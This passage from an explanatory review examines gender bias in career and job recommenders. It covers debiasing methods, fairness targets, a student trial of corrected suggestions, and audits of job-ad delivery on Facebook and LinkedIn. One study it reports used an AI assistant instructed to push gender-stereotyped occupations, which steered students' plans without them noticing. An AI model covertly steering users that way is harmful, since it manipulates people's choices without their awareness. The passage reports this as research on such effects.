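The loss is the usual measure of prediction error, and mean ε is the average gender gap in scores over all the careers. Islam and colleagues set the target to 0, which pushes the network towards demographic parity. The number λ sets how much weight the gap gets in training. They used 0.1, so a change that lowers mean ε by 0.2 is an improvement as long as it adds less than 0.02 to the loss. They chose this value by looking for the smallest gap they could reach without losing more than 2% of accuracy, measured by nDCG.

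The table shows the effect of each correction, alone and together.

| Version | Facebook, hit rate at 10 | Facebook, mean ε | MovieLens, hit rate at 5 | MovieLens, mean ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network, uncorrected | 0.559 | 0.376 | 0.667 | 0.188 |
| Projection only | 0.557 | 0.363 | 0.667 | 0.097 |
| Penalty only | 0.556 | 0.314 | 0.665 | 0.120 |
| Both (NFCF) | 0.551 | 0.302 | 0.670 | 0.083 |
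| Penalty only, no pre-training | 0.339 | 0.613 | 0.493 | 0.112 |

With both corrections, the typical ratio between men's and women's average scores fell from about 1.46 to 1.35 on Facebook and from about 1.21 to 1.09 on MovieLens. The hit rate barely changed. With about 1,500 people in the MovieLens test, chance alone could move it by about a percentage point. The corrected network's hit rate was still about nine points higher than that of a fixed list of the five most common occupations.

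The penalty accounted for most of the two corrections' reduction in ε on Facebook, and the projection for most of it on MovieLens. But on Facebook, pre-training had already lowered ε by 0.409, from 0.785 to 0.376, while the two corrections together lowered it by only another 0.074. The penalty without pre-training left a much larger gap than pre-training without any correction. A designer with data like these should therefore fix overfitting before bias. On MovieLens the corrections mattered more, lowering ε by 0.105 after pre-training had lowered it by 0.056.

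### Which careers the corrected network suggests

Islam and colleagues also compared the share of women in a career with the share of women among people who got it as their first suggestion. Women made up 27% of computer science students in the Facebook data but 48% of the people who got the subject as NFCF's first suggestion. In the MovieLens data, they made up 97% of homemakers but 50% of the people who got homemaking as the first suggestion.

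Shares close to 50% greatly reduce the gender gap but fall short of demographic parity, because neither dataset is half women. Women are 62% of the Facebook users with a major, so under parity they would get 62% of the computer science suggestions. If the test group had the same mix, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to get that suggestion, compared with 4.4 times as likely to study the subject. On MovieLens, 28% of the users are women, so an even split means that women were about 2.6 times as likely as men to get homemaking as a suggestion, compared with nearly 80 times as likely to be homemakers in the data.

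The most frequent suggestions for women and men also became much more alike. With NFCF, eight of the ten most frequent majors on Facebook were the same for both, including psychology, nursing and business administration. Graphic design and criminal justice were only on the men's list, and theatre and sociology only on the women's. Computer science, medicine, law and finance had been only on the men's list with the network that had no pre-training, but NFCF's lists included none of them. The lists became more equal partly because men lost these suggestions, which doesn't help a woman who might have liked computer science.

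On MovieLens, NFCF's five most frequent suggestions for men were student, executive, academic, technician/engineer, and programmer. These are the five most common occupations in the data, in the same order. The women's list has the same five, with two in swapped positions. The lists show that a recommender can treat men and women equally and still give fairly generic advice, although an accurate recommender might well produce such lists too, since common occupations should come up often.

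### Cheaper corrections

Islam and colleagues compared NFCF with simpler ways to reduce the gap.

| Method | Facebook, hit rate at 10 | Facebook, mean ε | MovieLens, hit rate at 5 | MovieLens, mean ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCF | 0.551 | 0.302 | 0.670 | 0.083 |
| Projection, then a simple classifier | 0.419 | 0.407 | 0.514 | 0.229 |
| Resampling, neural network | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.443 | 0.144 |
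| Resampling, matrix factorisation | 0.103 | 0.756 | 0.542 | 0.103 |

The simple classifier, from the researchers' earlier work, uses the same projected embeddings but learns careers from scratch, without the pre-trained network or the penalty. On MovieLens its ε of 0.229 is higher than that of the uncorrected pre-trained network, so removing the gender direction from the embeddings does not guarantee a small gap in the suggestions.

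Resampling means leaving out some of the larger group so that the model trains on equal numbers of women and men. This stops the larger group from dominating but doesn't change the gender differences in career choice. If 10% of women and 1% of men study nursing, the same will be true of a random 500 women and 500 men. Resampling also discards data. With matrix factorisation on Facebook, it lowered the hit rate to the level of a random order and increased ε from 0.661 to 0.756.

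A designer could instead balance each career separately, removing people until it has as many women as men. *Fair Heterogeneous Network Embeddings* (2021) tested this on data from the same two sources. Only about three of the 92 MovieLens homemakers are men, so balancing that whole group would leave about six people. The method worked well on MovieLens overall but poorly on Facebook, where it removed more of the data.

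The same study found a clearer loss of accuracy from reducing the gender gap than Islam and colleagues did. It measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if a person's actual career is ranked first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on, then averages the points. Under a loose limit on the gender gap, the best method scored 0.347 on Facebook and 0.415 on MovieLens. Under a strict limit, the best scores were 0.326 and 0.395, about 5% to 6% lower. In these data, correction seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. Two methods did best on Facebook under the strict limit. One combined projection with a sampling rule that gives more weight to the rarer gender in each career. The other was a graph neural network, which learns from the links between people, pages and careers, with a penalty on the parity gap.

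### Training against a second network

The projection removes only the difference in averages. Adversarial training tries to remove anything that a second network, the adversary, can use to infer gender. The adversary learns to predict gender from the embeddings, while the recommender learns to make good recommendations and to make the adversary fail. *FedAU2* (2025) writes the recommender's side of this as minimising

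recommendation loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary's loss is high when it predicts gender badly, so subtracting this loss rewards embeddings that hide gender. Because the adversary is a neural network, it can find patterns such as the distance from 1.4 in the earlier example.

Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) applied the method to job recommendation in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, using 904,576 anonymised résumés from a recruitment company. They represented each résumé by the average of its word embeddings and inferred the job seeker's gender from the first name. They trained one network to rewrite the résumé embeddings, a second to predict which of 21 industries interested the person, and an adversary to predict gender. To test the effect on recommendations, they matched 10,000 résumés to the most similar of 23,501 vacancies.

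| | Original embeddings | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for inferring gender | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Pay in suggested jobs, women | €25.28 an hour | €27.06 an hour |
| Pay in suggested jobs, men | €26.09 an hour | €27.15 an hour |
| Estimated gap per year | €1,680 | €180 |
| Industries of interest correctly identified | 37% | 21% |

With adversarial embeddings, the pay gap almost disappeared and was not statistically significant. Replacing gendered words such as "she" and "he" with neutral ones had widened it to €1,900. But the adversarial embeddings also retained much less information about what people wanted. For legal work, the classifier identified 9% of interested people, down from 45%. Average pay in the suggested jobs rose for both genders, which Rus and colleagues welcome, but a better-paid job is not a better suggestion if the person has no interest in it. The change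 also varied by industry, with the gap narrowing in 16 and widening in the other five.

The embeddings still contained a lot of information about gender (AUC 0.82), even though the pay gap had nearly disappeared. So gender information can remain in the embeddings without causing a particular difference in the recommendations.

### Unlearning gender after training

Adversarial training is slow, and *RAID* (2025) describes it as unstable. Attribute unlearning instead edits the user embeddings after the recommender has been trained. In *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) repeated their earlier tests of two such methods. One compares individual users with each other, and the other compares the overall distributions of women's and men's embeddings. The researchers then tried to infer gender with a neural network and with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision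 trees. The table gives their results for neural collaborative filtering on MovieLens 1M, where the task was to recommend films.

| Method | Gender AUC, neural network | Gender AUC, XGBoost | Hit rate at 10, films | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.699 | – |
| Adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.698 | 6,599 seconds |
| Unlearning, user to user | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.622 | 257 seconds |
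| Unlearning, distributions | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.681 | 27 seconds |

User-to-user unlearning seemed to hide much of the information about gender from the neural network, but XGBoost could then infer gender perfectly. The method must have left a regular pattern in the embeddings that decision trees could detect. The score of 0.39 is also less reassuring than it looks, because reversing the classifier's predictions gives 0.61. Adversarial training did well here, but on the smaller MovieLens 100K dataset it made gender slightly easier to infer, raising the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77.

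These methods could help with a weakness of NFCF. Islam and colleagues designed and tested it for gender alone, and say it is unclear how to calculate the direction for several attributes at once. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes a separate version of the embeddings for each attribute, reduces the information about that attribute in it, and then takes a weighted average of the versions. Adding another attribute later does not require retraining the recommender. For gender alone on MovieLens 1M, the method lowered the balanced accuracy of gender inference from 76% to 47%, where guessing gives 50%. Across all the paper's tests, which covered films and a short-video app, it reduced recommendation quality by 3.4% on average, compared with 30.3% for an adversarial method.

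Removing personal attributes is easier in film recommendation than in career advice, however. Yu and colleagues removed occupation, among other attributes. That is sensible for a film service that wants to protect its users' privacy, but a career recommender needs to know about occupation. Since gender and occupation are related, removing gender is likely to remove some of the information about occupation too.

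Claims that gender has been completely removed also call for caution. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, tested corrected film recommenders only on people who were not in the training data. With their best model, a classifier could still infer gender with an AUC of about 0.6. They argue that studies reporting 0.5, which is chance level, usually tested people whose gender the model had already used in training, or used a classifier that had overfitted. Islam and colleagues learned the embeddings of their test users together with everyone else's, so their results do not show how well the correction works for someone who joins later.

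Vassøy and colleagues also tried to infer gender from the 40 films that each model recommended. When the AUC for the embeddings had fallen to about 0.6, the AUC for the recommended lists was already close to 0.5. Removing more gender information from the embeddings would then risk worse recommendations without making them more equal. Two models with the same AUC for their embeddings could also differ in how much their recommendations revealed about users' gender. The way to check a career recommender is therefore to compare the careers it suggests to women and men.

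All of these corrections require gender labels for at least some people during training. A company that lacks this information may infer it, as Rus and colleagues did from names. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) uses a job advertising dataset whose gender labels were inferred from users' behaviour. With such labels, a correction equalises treatment between people with typically female and typically male behaviour. It may miss a woman whose tastes are unusual for women, even if she faces the same barriers as other women.

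### Whether women and men should get equal recommendations

NFCF aims for demographic parity, which would mean suggesting each career equally often to women and men. One reason to choose this target is that the data may reflect social pressure. If stereotypes and a lack of role models have kept women out of computer science, a recommender that copies the existing proportions puts the same pressure on the next group of students. Vassøy and colleagues give career data as an example of records one may reasonably distrust, because many occupations that were once mostly male or mostly female are now more balanced.

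A recommender can also affect the data that later recommenders learn from. *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World* (Fawaz, 2019) describes this problem, drawing on work on LinkedIn's job recommendations. People can click only on jobs they see. If a system rarely shows engineering jobs to women, it collects few signs that women want them, and the next version learns to show women even fewer of these jobs.

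The case against parity is that women and men may want different work on average, even without such pressures. Measured interests differ widely, especially in engineering. Islam and colleagues accept this possibility, and the 2020 version of their paper states that parity is appropriate only when preferences have no legitimate relationship to gender, and that enforcing it elsewhere may significantly damage recommendations. They still enforce it for careers because they view the gender gap there as something to correct.

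Suppose that among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 50 women and 150 men would enjoy engineering, and that a recommender can identify all of them without error. If it must suggest engineering to 100 people of each gender, 50 women get a suggestion that does not suit them and 50 men miss one that does. If it can suggest engineering to 150 of each, everyone who would enjoy it gets the suggestion, and 100 women get one they can ignore. The harm from parity depends heavily on how many suggestions the recommender can make. Adding engineering to a list of ten ideas does a student very little harm, but making it the only suggestion could do a lot.

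The example also depends on the recommender correctly predicting who would enjoy the work. Suppose another 50 women would enjoy engineering but have never considered it because others discouraged them. The recommender should then suggest it to 100 women, and parity would bring the system closer to what people want. But parity determines only how many women get the suggestion, not which ones. Likes do not reliably show whether a woman lost interest or never had any, so some of the extra suggestions would go to the wrong people.

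The objection about preferences seems strong against exact parity for every career, since there is little reason to think men and women would be equally interested in all 169 majors. It is weaker against a partial correction like NFCF's, which left men 1.8 times as likely as women to get computer science as their first suggestion.

### Targets between parity and copying the data

Islam and colleagues describe a milder target, the data's own gender gap, which would penalize the network only for making the gap larger. This would probably have changed nothing on MovieLens, because homemakers alone seem to raise the data's mean ε above the uncorrected network's. And since the target applies to the average over all careers, a smaller gap in one career could offset a larger gap in another.

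*Fair Heterogeneous Network Embeddings* also uses a standard called equal opportunity, which requires the recommender to suggest a career at the same rate to the women and men who chose it. A recommender that suggested computer science to 60% of the men studying it but only 30% of the women would fail. Unlike parity, this standard allows a perfect predictor. It protects women who chose a mostly male field, but not women who would have liked the field and never entered it.

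Recruitment researchers often compare people with similar qualifications. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measures conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates for women and men within a relevant group of candidates. This requirement is easier to defend when filling a vacancy than when advising a teenager, whose qualifications may already reflect discouragement. For example, a girl who dropped physics at 16 would not count as comparable with a boy who kept it.

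Another option is to require the recommendations to be equally useful to women and men. In *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) measure how prominently a system ranks the jobs that each person is interested in. They warn that an overall average can hide opposite gaps, such as when the system serves women better on administrative jobs and men better on managerial ones, so they compare women and men within each category of job. Equally poor rankings would also pass this test, so they set a target level of usefulness that rankings must reach in each category. They note that a gap within a category may still partly reflect how often women and men are interested in those jobs.

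*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* proposes equalising only the average salary of the jobs recommended to women and men. Their recommendations could still differ because of differences in, for example, the flexibility or commuting time they want. This targets a concrete harm, unequal pay. However, a recommender could satisfy the requirement by suggesting well-paid nursing jobs to women and equally well-paid engineering jobs to men, which would leave the gender divide between occupations unchanged.

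### Accuracy measured against past choices

The main evidence that NFCF's corrections do little harm is that they reduce accuracy only slightly. But accuracy is measured by the hit rate, which counts a suggestion as correct only if it matches a career the person already has. A corrected recommender could therefore give better advice and have a lower hit rate. The small drop shows that the corrections kept most of the information that predicts people's recorded careers, but it doesn't show that the new suggestions suit them.

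A loss for one gender might also not show up in the combined hit rate. However, absolute unfairness, which compares the size of prediction errors for women and men, fell from 0.027 to 0.024 on Facebook and from 0.022 to 0.009 on MovieLens. This suggests the corrections did not shift the errors onto one gender, although the measure uses average scores rather than the lists people would see.

Fawaz similarly warns that, for job recommendations at LinkedIn, tests on biased past data may not predict how a system performs with real users. One remedy is to randomise some of what people see, so that the company learns how they respond to jobs the current model would not have shown them. For career advice, this would mean occasionally suggesting engineering to students whose likes do not point to it and recording their interest. This would provide evidence about suggestions that cannot be evaluated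 from past choices, though it would still miss students whom others had already persuaded that engineering was not for them.

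## A trial with students of corrected and uncorrected recommendations

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (2023), gave each of 202 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County three suggested college majors. The suggestions came either from a recommender that used the student's gender or from one corrected for gender. Students were more willing to consider the majors from the recommender that used gender. The researchers concluded that correcting an algorithm is not enough if its users are biased.

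### The two recommenders

In both recommenders, a neural network turned 16,619 Facebook users' likes into embeddings, and a logistic regression then scored 1,380 majors. Users had reported their own majors, so the list included jokes such as "Defense Against the Dark Arts".

The gender-aware recommender based each student's suggestions on what others of the same gender had studied. The corrected recommender learned from everyone and subtracted the gender direction from the embeddings, using the same projection as Islam and colleagues.

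Unlike Islam and colleagues' uncorrected models, the gender-aware recommender used each student's stated gender. The trial therefore compares a corrected recommender with one that deliberately uses gender, and it doesn't show how students would respond to one that neither uses gender nor corrects for it.

None of the students were in the Facebook data, so the researchers had to ask them about their tastes. A program sorted the 143,303 pages into 100 topics, each made up of pages that the same people tend to like. Three volunteers then helped choose 48 well-known items to represent the topics, and the students rated those. The Facebook users had liked about 210 pages each, so the recommenders had much less data on each student.

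The researchers randomly assigned each woman and man to one of the two recommenders. The five students who were non-binary or did not state their gender all got the corrected one.

The gender-aware recommender suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. With the corrected recommender, computer science made up 4.8% of men's suggestions and 4.1% of women's. Each percentage probably represents only six or seven suggestions.

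The researchers also measured the overall gender gap by taking the difference between women's and men's average scores for each major, then averaging these differences over all majors. An earlier version of the paper reports a much smaller improvement than the 2023 version.

| | Gender-aware | Corrected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook data, earlier version | 1.1445 | 1.1188 | 2% |
| Facebook data, 2023 version | 1.4524 | 1.1888 | 18% |
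| Suggestions in the trial | 3.5833 | 2.2083 | 38% |

The 2023 figures for the Facebook data are averages over 25 random splits into training and test data, so they are more reliable than the earlier ones. In the trial, the correction clearly made a difference.

### What the students accepted

Students said whether they would consider each suggested career. A "yes" counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The mean score was 0.372 for the gender-aware recommender and 0.279 for the corrected one, a drop of a quarter. Wang and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If their test treated all 606 answers as independent, the result is less certain than reported, because three answers from the same student are likely to be similar.

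Students also rated the gender-aware recommender slightly higher when asked whether they would use such a system again (3.47 against 3.20 out of 5) and whether they would recommend it to friends (3.52 against 3.27). These differences are weaker evidence because each had about a 9% probability of arising by chance.

To find out why acceptance differed, the researchers asked whether students saw each suggested major as male-dominated or female-dominated.

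| How the student saw the major | Mean acceptance |
|---|---|
| Dominated by the other gender | 0.23 |
| Neutral | 0.342 |
| Dominated by the student's own gender | 0.364 |

The "neutral" category consists mostly of "I don't know" answers, but it also includes every answer from students who were non-binary or did not state their gender. Acceptance was only slightly higher for majors associated with the student's own gender than for neutral ones, so the pattern looks more like students avoiding the other gender's fields than being drawn to those of their own.

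The avoidance came almost entirely from men. Their mean acceptance was 0.145 for majors they saw as female-dominated and 0.467 for those they saw as male-dominated, while women accepted both kinds about equally. Wang and colleagues suggest that higher pay and status may make male-dominated careers attractive to women. The figures for men come from few answers, since only about 120 of the 606 suggestions were for majors that students associated with the other gender.

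Few students expressed biased views when asked directly. Only 5.5% disagreed that gender stereotypes in career choice are undesirable, and 2% agreed that they would not want a career dominated by the other gender. Answers to the first question did not predict which majors students accepted, but answers to the second did. Students who did not mind entering a career dominated by the other gender accepted majors associated with either gender about equally. The rest, most of whom had chosen the neutral answer, preferred majors associated with their own gender. The researchers suspect that some students gave the answers they thought were socially acceptable.

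### How much avoidance can explain

Wang and colleagues argue that the corrected recommender did worse partly because 25% of its suggestions were majors that students associated with the other gender, compared with 15% for the gender-aware recommender. But this difference is too small to explain most of the gap in acceptance. Moving 10% of the suggestions from a mean acceptance of about 0.35 to 0.23 lowers the overall mean by only 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, but the actual drop was 0.093.

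Men's stronger reaction makes little difference to this. Even if all the extra suggestions of this kind had gone to men, the drop would have been about 0.10 × (0.467 − 0.145) = 0.032, a third of the actual drop.

If students in both groups accepted majors associated with the other gender at a rate of 0.23, their mean acceptance of all other majors was about 0.40 with the gender-aware recommender and 0.30 with the corrected one. Students avoiding the other gender's fields cannot explain that difference, so the corrected recommender's other suggestions must also have been less appealing.

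Overall acceptance is also a questionable measure of success for a system meant to widen people's choices. Under the same assumption, every 100 suggestions from the gender-aware recommender received about 3.5 points for majors associated with the other gender (15 × 0.23), and every 100 from the corrected one received about 5.8 (25 × 0.23). The corrected recommender was less popular, but it probably led students to consider more majors that were unusual for their gender.

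### Other differences between the recommenders

The two recommenders differed in more than their treatment of gender. Logistic regression gives each major a fixed number of points, called an intercept, which is higher for common majors. The corrected recommender dropped the intercepts to reduce the advantage of popular majors. Wang and colleagues mention this when they describe the system, but leave it out of their list of differences.

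Dropping the intercepts can change which major is suggested. Suppose psychology has an intercept of 2 and puppetry −2, and a student's tastes add 0.5 for psychology and 1 for puppetry. With the intercepts, psychology scores 2.5 and puppetry −1, so psychology ranks higher. Without them, puppetry ranks higher, with 1 to psychology's 0.5. Many students would probably be less willing to consider an unfamiliar major, whichever gender they associate with it. This could explain why acceptance also fell for majors that students did not associate with the other gender.

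The projection may also have made the suggestions less suitable, by removing some information about students' tastes along with their gender.

On the Facebook data, both recommenders were close to guessing, though the researchers describe them as equally accurate. The table compares their nDCG, where a perfect ranking scores 1, with the score a random order of the 1,380 majors would get if each person had one major.

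| Part of the list | Random order | Gender-aware | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 majors | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 0.0024 |
| First 10 majors | 0.0033 | 0.0041 | 0.0057 |
| First 20 majors | 0.0051 | 0.0065 | 0.0089 |

The earlier version of the paper gives 0.005 and 0.010 for the first ten majors, which are also very low. If 1% of the Facebook users studied psychology, a list that put psychology first for everyone would score at least 0.01. The test is strict because it counts a closely related major as wrong, but scores this low still do not show that the recommenders were equally good at finding majors that suit people. Islam and colleagues' corrected network did far better on an easier test with fewer majors, and students might have responded differently to its suggestions.

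Most of the students were also poorly placed to judge the suggestions. According to the earlier version, only 18.3% of the 202 students (about 37) were open to changing their major. A student who has settled on a major may judge a suggestion by how close it is to that choice. If the student's major is typical for their gender, this favours a recommender that suggests what others of that gender studied. Acceptance would then have the same problem as the hit rate, since both are higher when suggestions match choices already made.

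### Bias or a reasonable expectation

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased person may still avoid a field dominated by the other gender if they expect discrimination or slower promotion there. Broso, Gallice and Muratori include this kind of pressure in an economic model. In the model, people face a social penalty for working in a field that others consider more suitable for the other gender, and the penalty shrinks as more people do so. Fields can therefore remain divided by gender even if many people would prefer to cross over, because the first to enter face the largest penalty.

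Expecting a lower chance of success can have a similar effect. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, model how job seekers decide whether to apply for a vacancy. In simplified form, the job is worth applying for if its value to the person exceeds

a constant + (cost of applying + cost of rejection) ÷ chance of being hired

The constant mainly reflects what the person could expect from continuing to search. If the two costs add up to 1, the job must be worth 2 more than the constant when the chance of being hired is 50%, and 5 more when it is 20%. A woman and a man who like an engineering job equally could therefore make different decisions if she expects employers to treat her worse.

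However, expected treatment alone does not explain the trial's results very well. Broso and colleagues cite evidence that women in male-dominated jobs are less satisfied than men in female-dominated jobs, which would give women more reason to avoid the other gender's fields. In the trial, it was men who avoided them. Better pay could outweigh the expected treatment for women, but the trial did not measure what pay or treatment students expected.

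Men may also avoid these fields for reasons other than the number of women in them. In *Breaking Gender Barriers*, Delfino (2024) varied the recruitment messages for social work in the UK, a female-dominated job. Showing a photograph of a male worker did not affect how many men applied, but more men applied when the message gave a lower figure for the share of past workers who had received high evaluations. A photograph is a weak signal, but its lack of effect casts doubt on the many campaigns that, Delfino notes, promote images of men in jobs such as nursing and teaching.

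### A trial that could separate the explanations

A better trial would change one thing at a time, as in the table below.

| What varies at random | What stays the same | What a difference in acceptance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the recommender uses the projection | Training data and intercepts | The correction itself makes suggestions more or less appealing |
| Whether it uses the intercepts | Training data and projection | Students prefer common majors |
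| The share of women that students see beside a major | The major | Students avoid fields dominated by the other gender |
| Information about how women or men fare as a minority there | The major and the share of women | Students avoid fields where they expect bad treatment |

The third comparison has a precedent in Hart's *Are Occupations Associated with Women Devalued?*, which reports survey experiments that described the same occupation to some people as mostly female and to others as mostly male. The experiments separately varied whether the work seemed to need traits that people associate with women or with men. Using the same occupation avoids a weakness of the student trial, in which a man's lower acceptance of nursing could reflect less interest in the work, discomfort with a mostly female field, or both. A career service should not give students false figures, but it could choose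 at random between two true ones, such as the share of women nationally and the share at the student's own university.

Such a trial would need many more than 202 students, preferably ones who have not yet chosen a major. It should also record which courses they later take, since students can say "yes" to a suggestion without following it.

### Whether suggestions change what people consider

Wang and colleagues later asked 20 of their participants what would make them more likely to accept corrected suggestions. An explanation of bias and fairness in the system scored highest, at 4.20 out of 5. Suggesting the field as a minor or an addition to their current major came next, at 4.10. Success stories about people of their own gender scored only 3.30, and one participant objected that such stories make the underrepresented group look like an anomaly. These answers are useful for designing a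 trial, but people often misjudge what would persuade them.

Career suggestions can affect what people do, at least when they are actively looking for work. *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience* (Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari, 2025) reports a randomised trial with over 1,250 participants. Recommendations based on either skills or past jobs tended to increase the chance of finding work, and those based on skills were particularly effective for some people with limited experience.

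Bied and colleagues compared kinds of job recommendations in two field experiments with the French public employment service. In the first, job seekers responded better to suggestions that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to suggestions based on either alone. The researchers also warn that an application shows only that a job seemed worth applying for, not how much the person would gain from it. But in their data, a recommender based on predicted applications came close to the one designed to benefit job seekers most. Acceptance may therefore be a reasonable guide to what helps people, provided they can judge the options well.

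A recommender could also suggest more unusual careers by using different information about people. *Rethinking STEM Career Guidance*, a 2026 conference paper, matched 758 US adults to occupations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In several of these occupations, matching on skills or personality identified a larger proportion of women as a good fit than matching on interests or knowledge. A woman might take such a suggestion more seriously if the system pointed to her skills, but the study did not test whether participants would accept their matches.

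There is also evidence that stereotyped suggestions can influence the careers people propose for others. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictitious graduate with either a male or a female name and matching pronouns. Some wrote alone, some with a neutral AI assistant, and some with an assistant instructed to suggest stereotyped occupations. An occupation counted as stereotyped if more than 60% of its US workers were of the graduate's gender.

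| Help with the plan | Plans with a stereotyped occupation |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| Neutral assistant | 39.0% |
| Biased assistant | 71.4% |

The biased assistant had its largest effect on plans for women. Students chose a female-dominated occupation in 70% of these plans when they used the biased assistant, compared with 15% when they used the neutral one. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions.

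The same experiment suggests that people do not always resist unusual careers. With the neutral assistant, 60% of the plans for women recommended a male-dominated occupation. But the students were choosing for an invented person, so they may have been more open to suggestions than they would be about their own careers.

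## Facebook's delivery of job advertisements

Employers pay Facebook to show job advertisements to its users, and Facebook predicts which users are likely to respond. Researchers call this step ad delivery. Users can't respond to a job advertisement they never see, whereas the students in the trial saw the suggestions and could turn them down. Unlike the recommenders that name a career, ad delivery chooses one advertisement at a time for each person, and job advertisements compete with advertisements for things like shoes and holidays. It also involves real jobs, and outsiders can test it by buying advertisements.

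### How an auction decides who sees a vacancy

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, describe the process from Facebook's own documentation. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The employer supplies a text, an image and a link, and chooses an audience, such as all adults in a country. It also sets a budget and an objective, such as getting as many clicks as possible.
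2. Whenever someone in that audience is using Facebook and there is room for an advertisement, Facebook holds an auction among all the advertisers who want to reach that person.
3. Facebook gives each advertisement a "total value", which combines the bid, the estimated chance that people will act on the advertisement, and its quality and relevance to this user. The highest total value wins, so a relevant advertisement can beat one with a higher bid.
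4. Facebook records how people respond and uses this history to steer later advertisements.

An invented example shows how a gender gap can arise even when the employer has not asked for one. A garage offers €1 for each click on its advertisement for a mechanic. If Facebook predicts a 3% chance that someone will click, the advertisement is worth 3 cents in that person's auction, leaving quality aside. If the best rival advertisement is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 4 cents, the garage's advertisement wins 75% of these auctions. The table assumes equal numbers of auctions for women and men, and changes only the women's figures.

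| Situation | Women's auctions won | Men's auctions won | Men's share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same predictions and same competition | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Predicted chance of a click is 2% for women | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Rivals are worth up to 5 cents for women | 60% | 75% | 56% |
| Both | 40% | 75% | 65% |

The gap can be much larger. If the best competing ad were always worth 2.5 cents, a job ad worth 3 cents for men and 2 cents for women would win every auction for a man's attention and lose every auction for a woman's. This could happen without Facebook knowing anyone's gender, if likes act as a proxy for it.

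The effect in the third row does not involve a difference in predicted interest. Ali and colleagues tested it by running the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest, probably because other advertisers compete harder for women, so a low-budget campaign loses more of the auctions to reach them. An employer with little to spend may therefore reach fewer women without intending to. The test followed up an earlier study in which advertisements for careers in science and technology reached more men, even though women were more likely to click.

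### Eleven jobs advertised to the same audience

Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, starting with advertisements for products. More than 75% of the people shown a bodybuilding advertisement were men, and more than 90% of those shown a cosmetics advertisement were women, although both advertisements had the same budget and target audience. The image had the largest effect on who saw an advertisement. When the researchers swapped the two images after about six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, while women's and men's click rates barely changed.

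This suggested that Facebook's software was analysing the images without waiting to see who clicked. To check, the researchers took five images likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but a computer could still read the picture. Among all US users, the audience was about 58% men for advertisements with hidden "male" images and about 44% men for those with hidden "female" images. Viewers could not have caused this difference, since they all saw the same thing. Facebook must have used the image file to predict who would be interested, presumably based on what it had learned from earlier advertisements.

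The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, linking each advertisement to real vacancies. They made five versions of each advertisement, four showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman, and one showing no people. All the advertisements ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and budget, and with clicks as the objective.

| Job | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | Over 90% men, over 70% white |
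| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |

The advertisements ran at the same time and targeted the same people, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. That competition may explain why an average audience is not half women, but it cannot explain why the cashier and lumber audiences differed so much. The content of the advertisements must have caused that difference. However, each job had its own wording and pictures, so the test doesn't show how much of the skew came from the job itself. Ali and colleagues also caution that their results apply to their own advertisements, not to all lumberjack advertisements.

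### Separating qualifications from gender

A platform could defend such results by arguing that more men are qualified to fell trees. This defence matters because US law lets employers prefer people with qualifications that a job truly requires. To rule out this explanation, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but have different proportions of women and men.

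| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% men) | Instacart (over 50% women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% women among all staff) | Netflix (35% women in technical jobs) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women in jewellery shops) |

The two advertisements in a pair ran at the same time for the same target audience, with neutral text and an image of a company logo or office. If delivery depended only on qualifications, women should make up about the same share of the people shown each advertisement. The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, using different groups of people from North Carolina's voter records. They asked both platforms to find people likely to act on the advertisement, as an employer seeking applicants probably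 would.

Facebook reports the gender of viewers, but LinkedIn reports only their location. The researchers therefore uploaded only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed their gender. They compared each pair with a standard test:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and s is the share of women in both combined. A difference counts as significant if Z is above 1.96. In one LinkedIn run, women were 233 of the 474 identifiable viewers for Domino's (49.2%) and 232 of the 426 for Instacart (54.5%). That gives a Z of about 1.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

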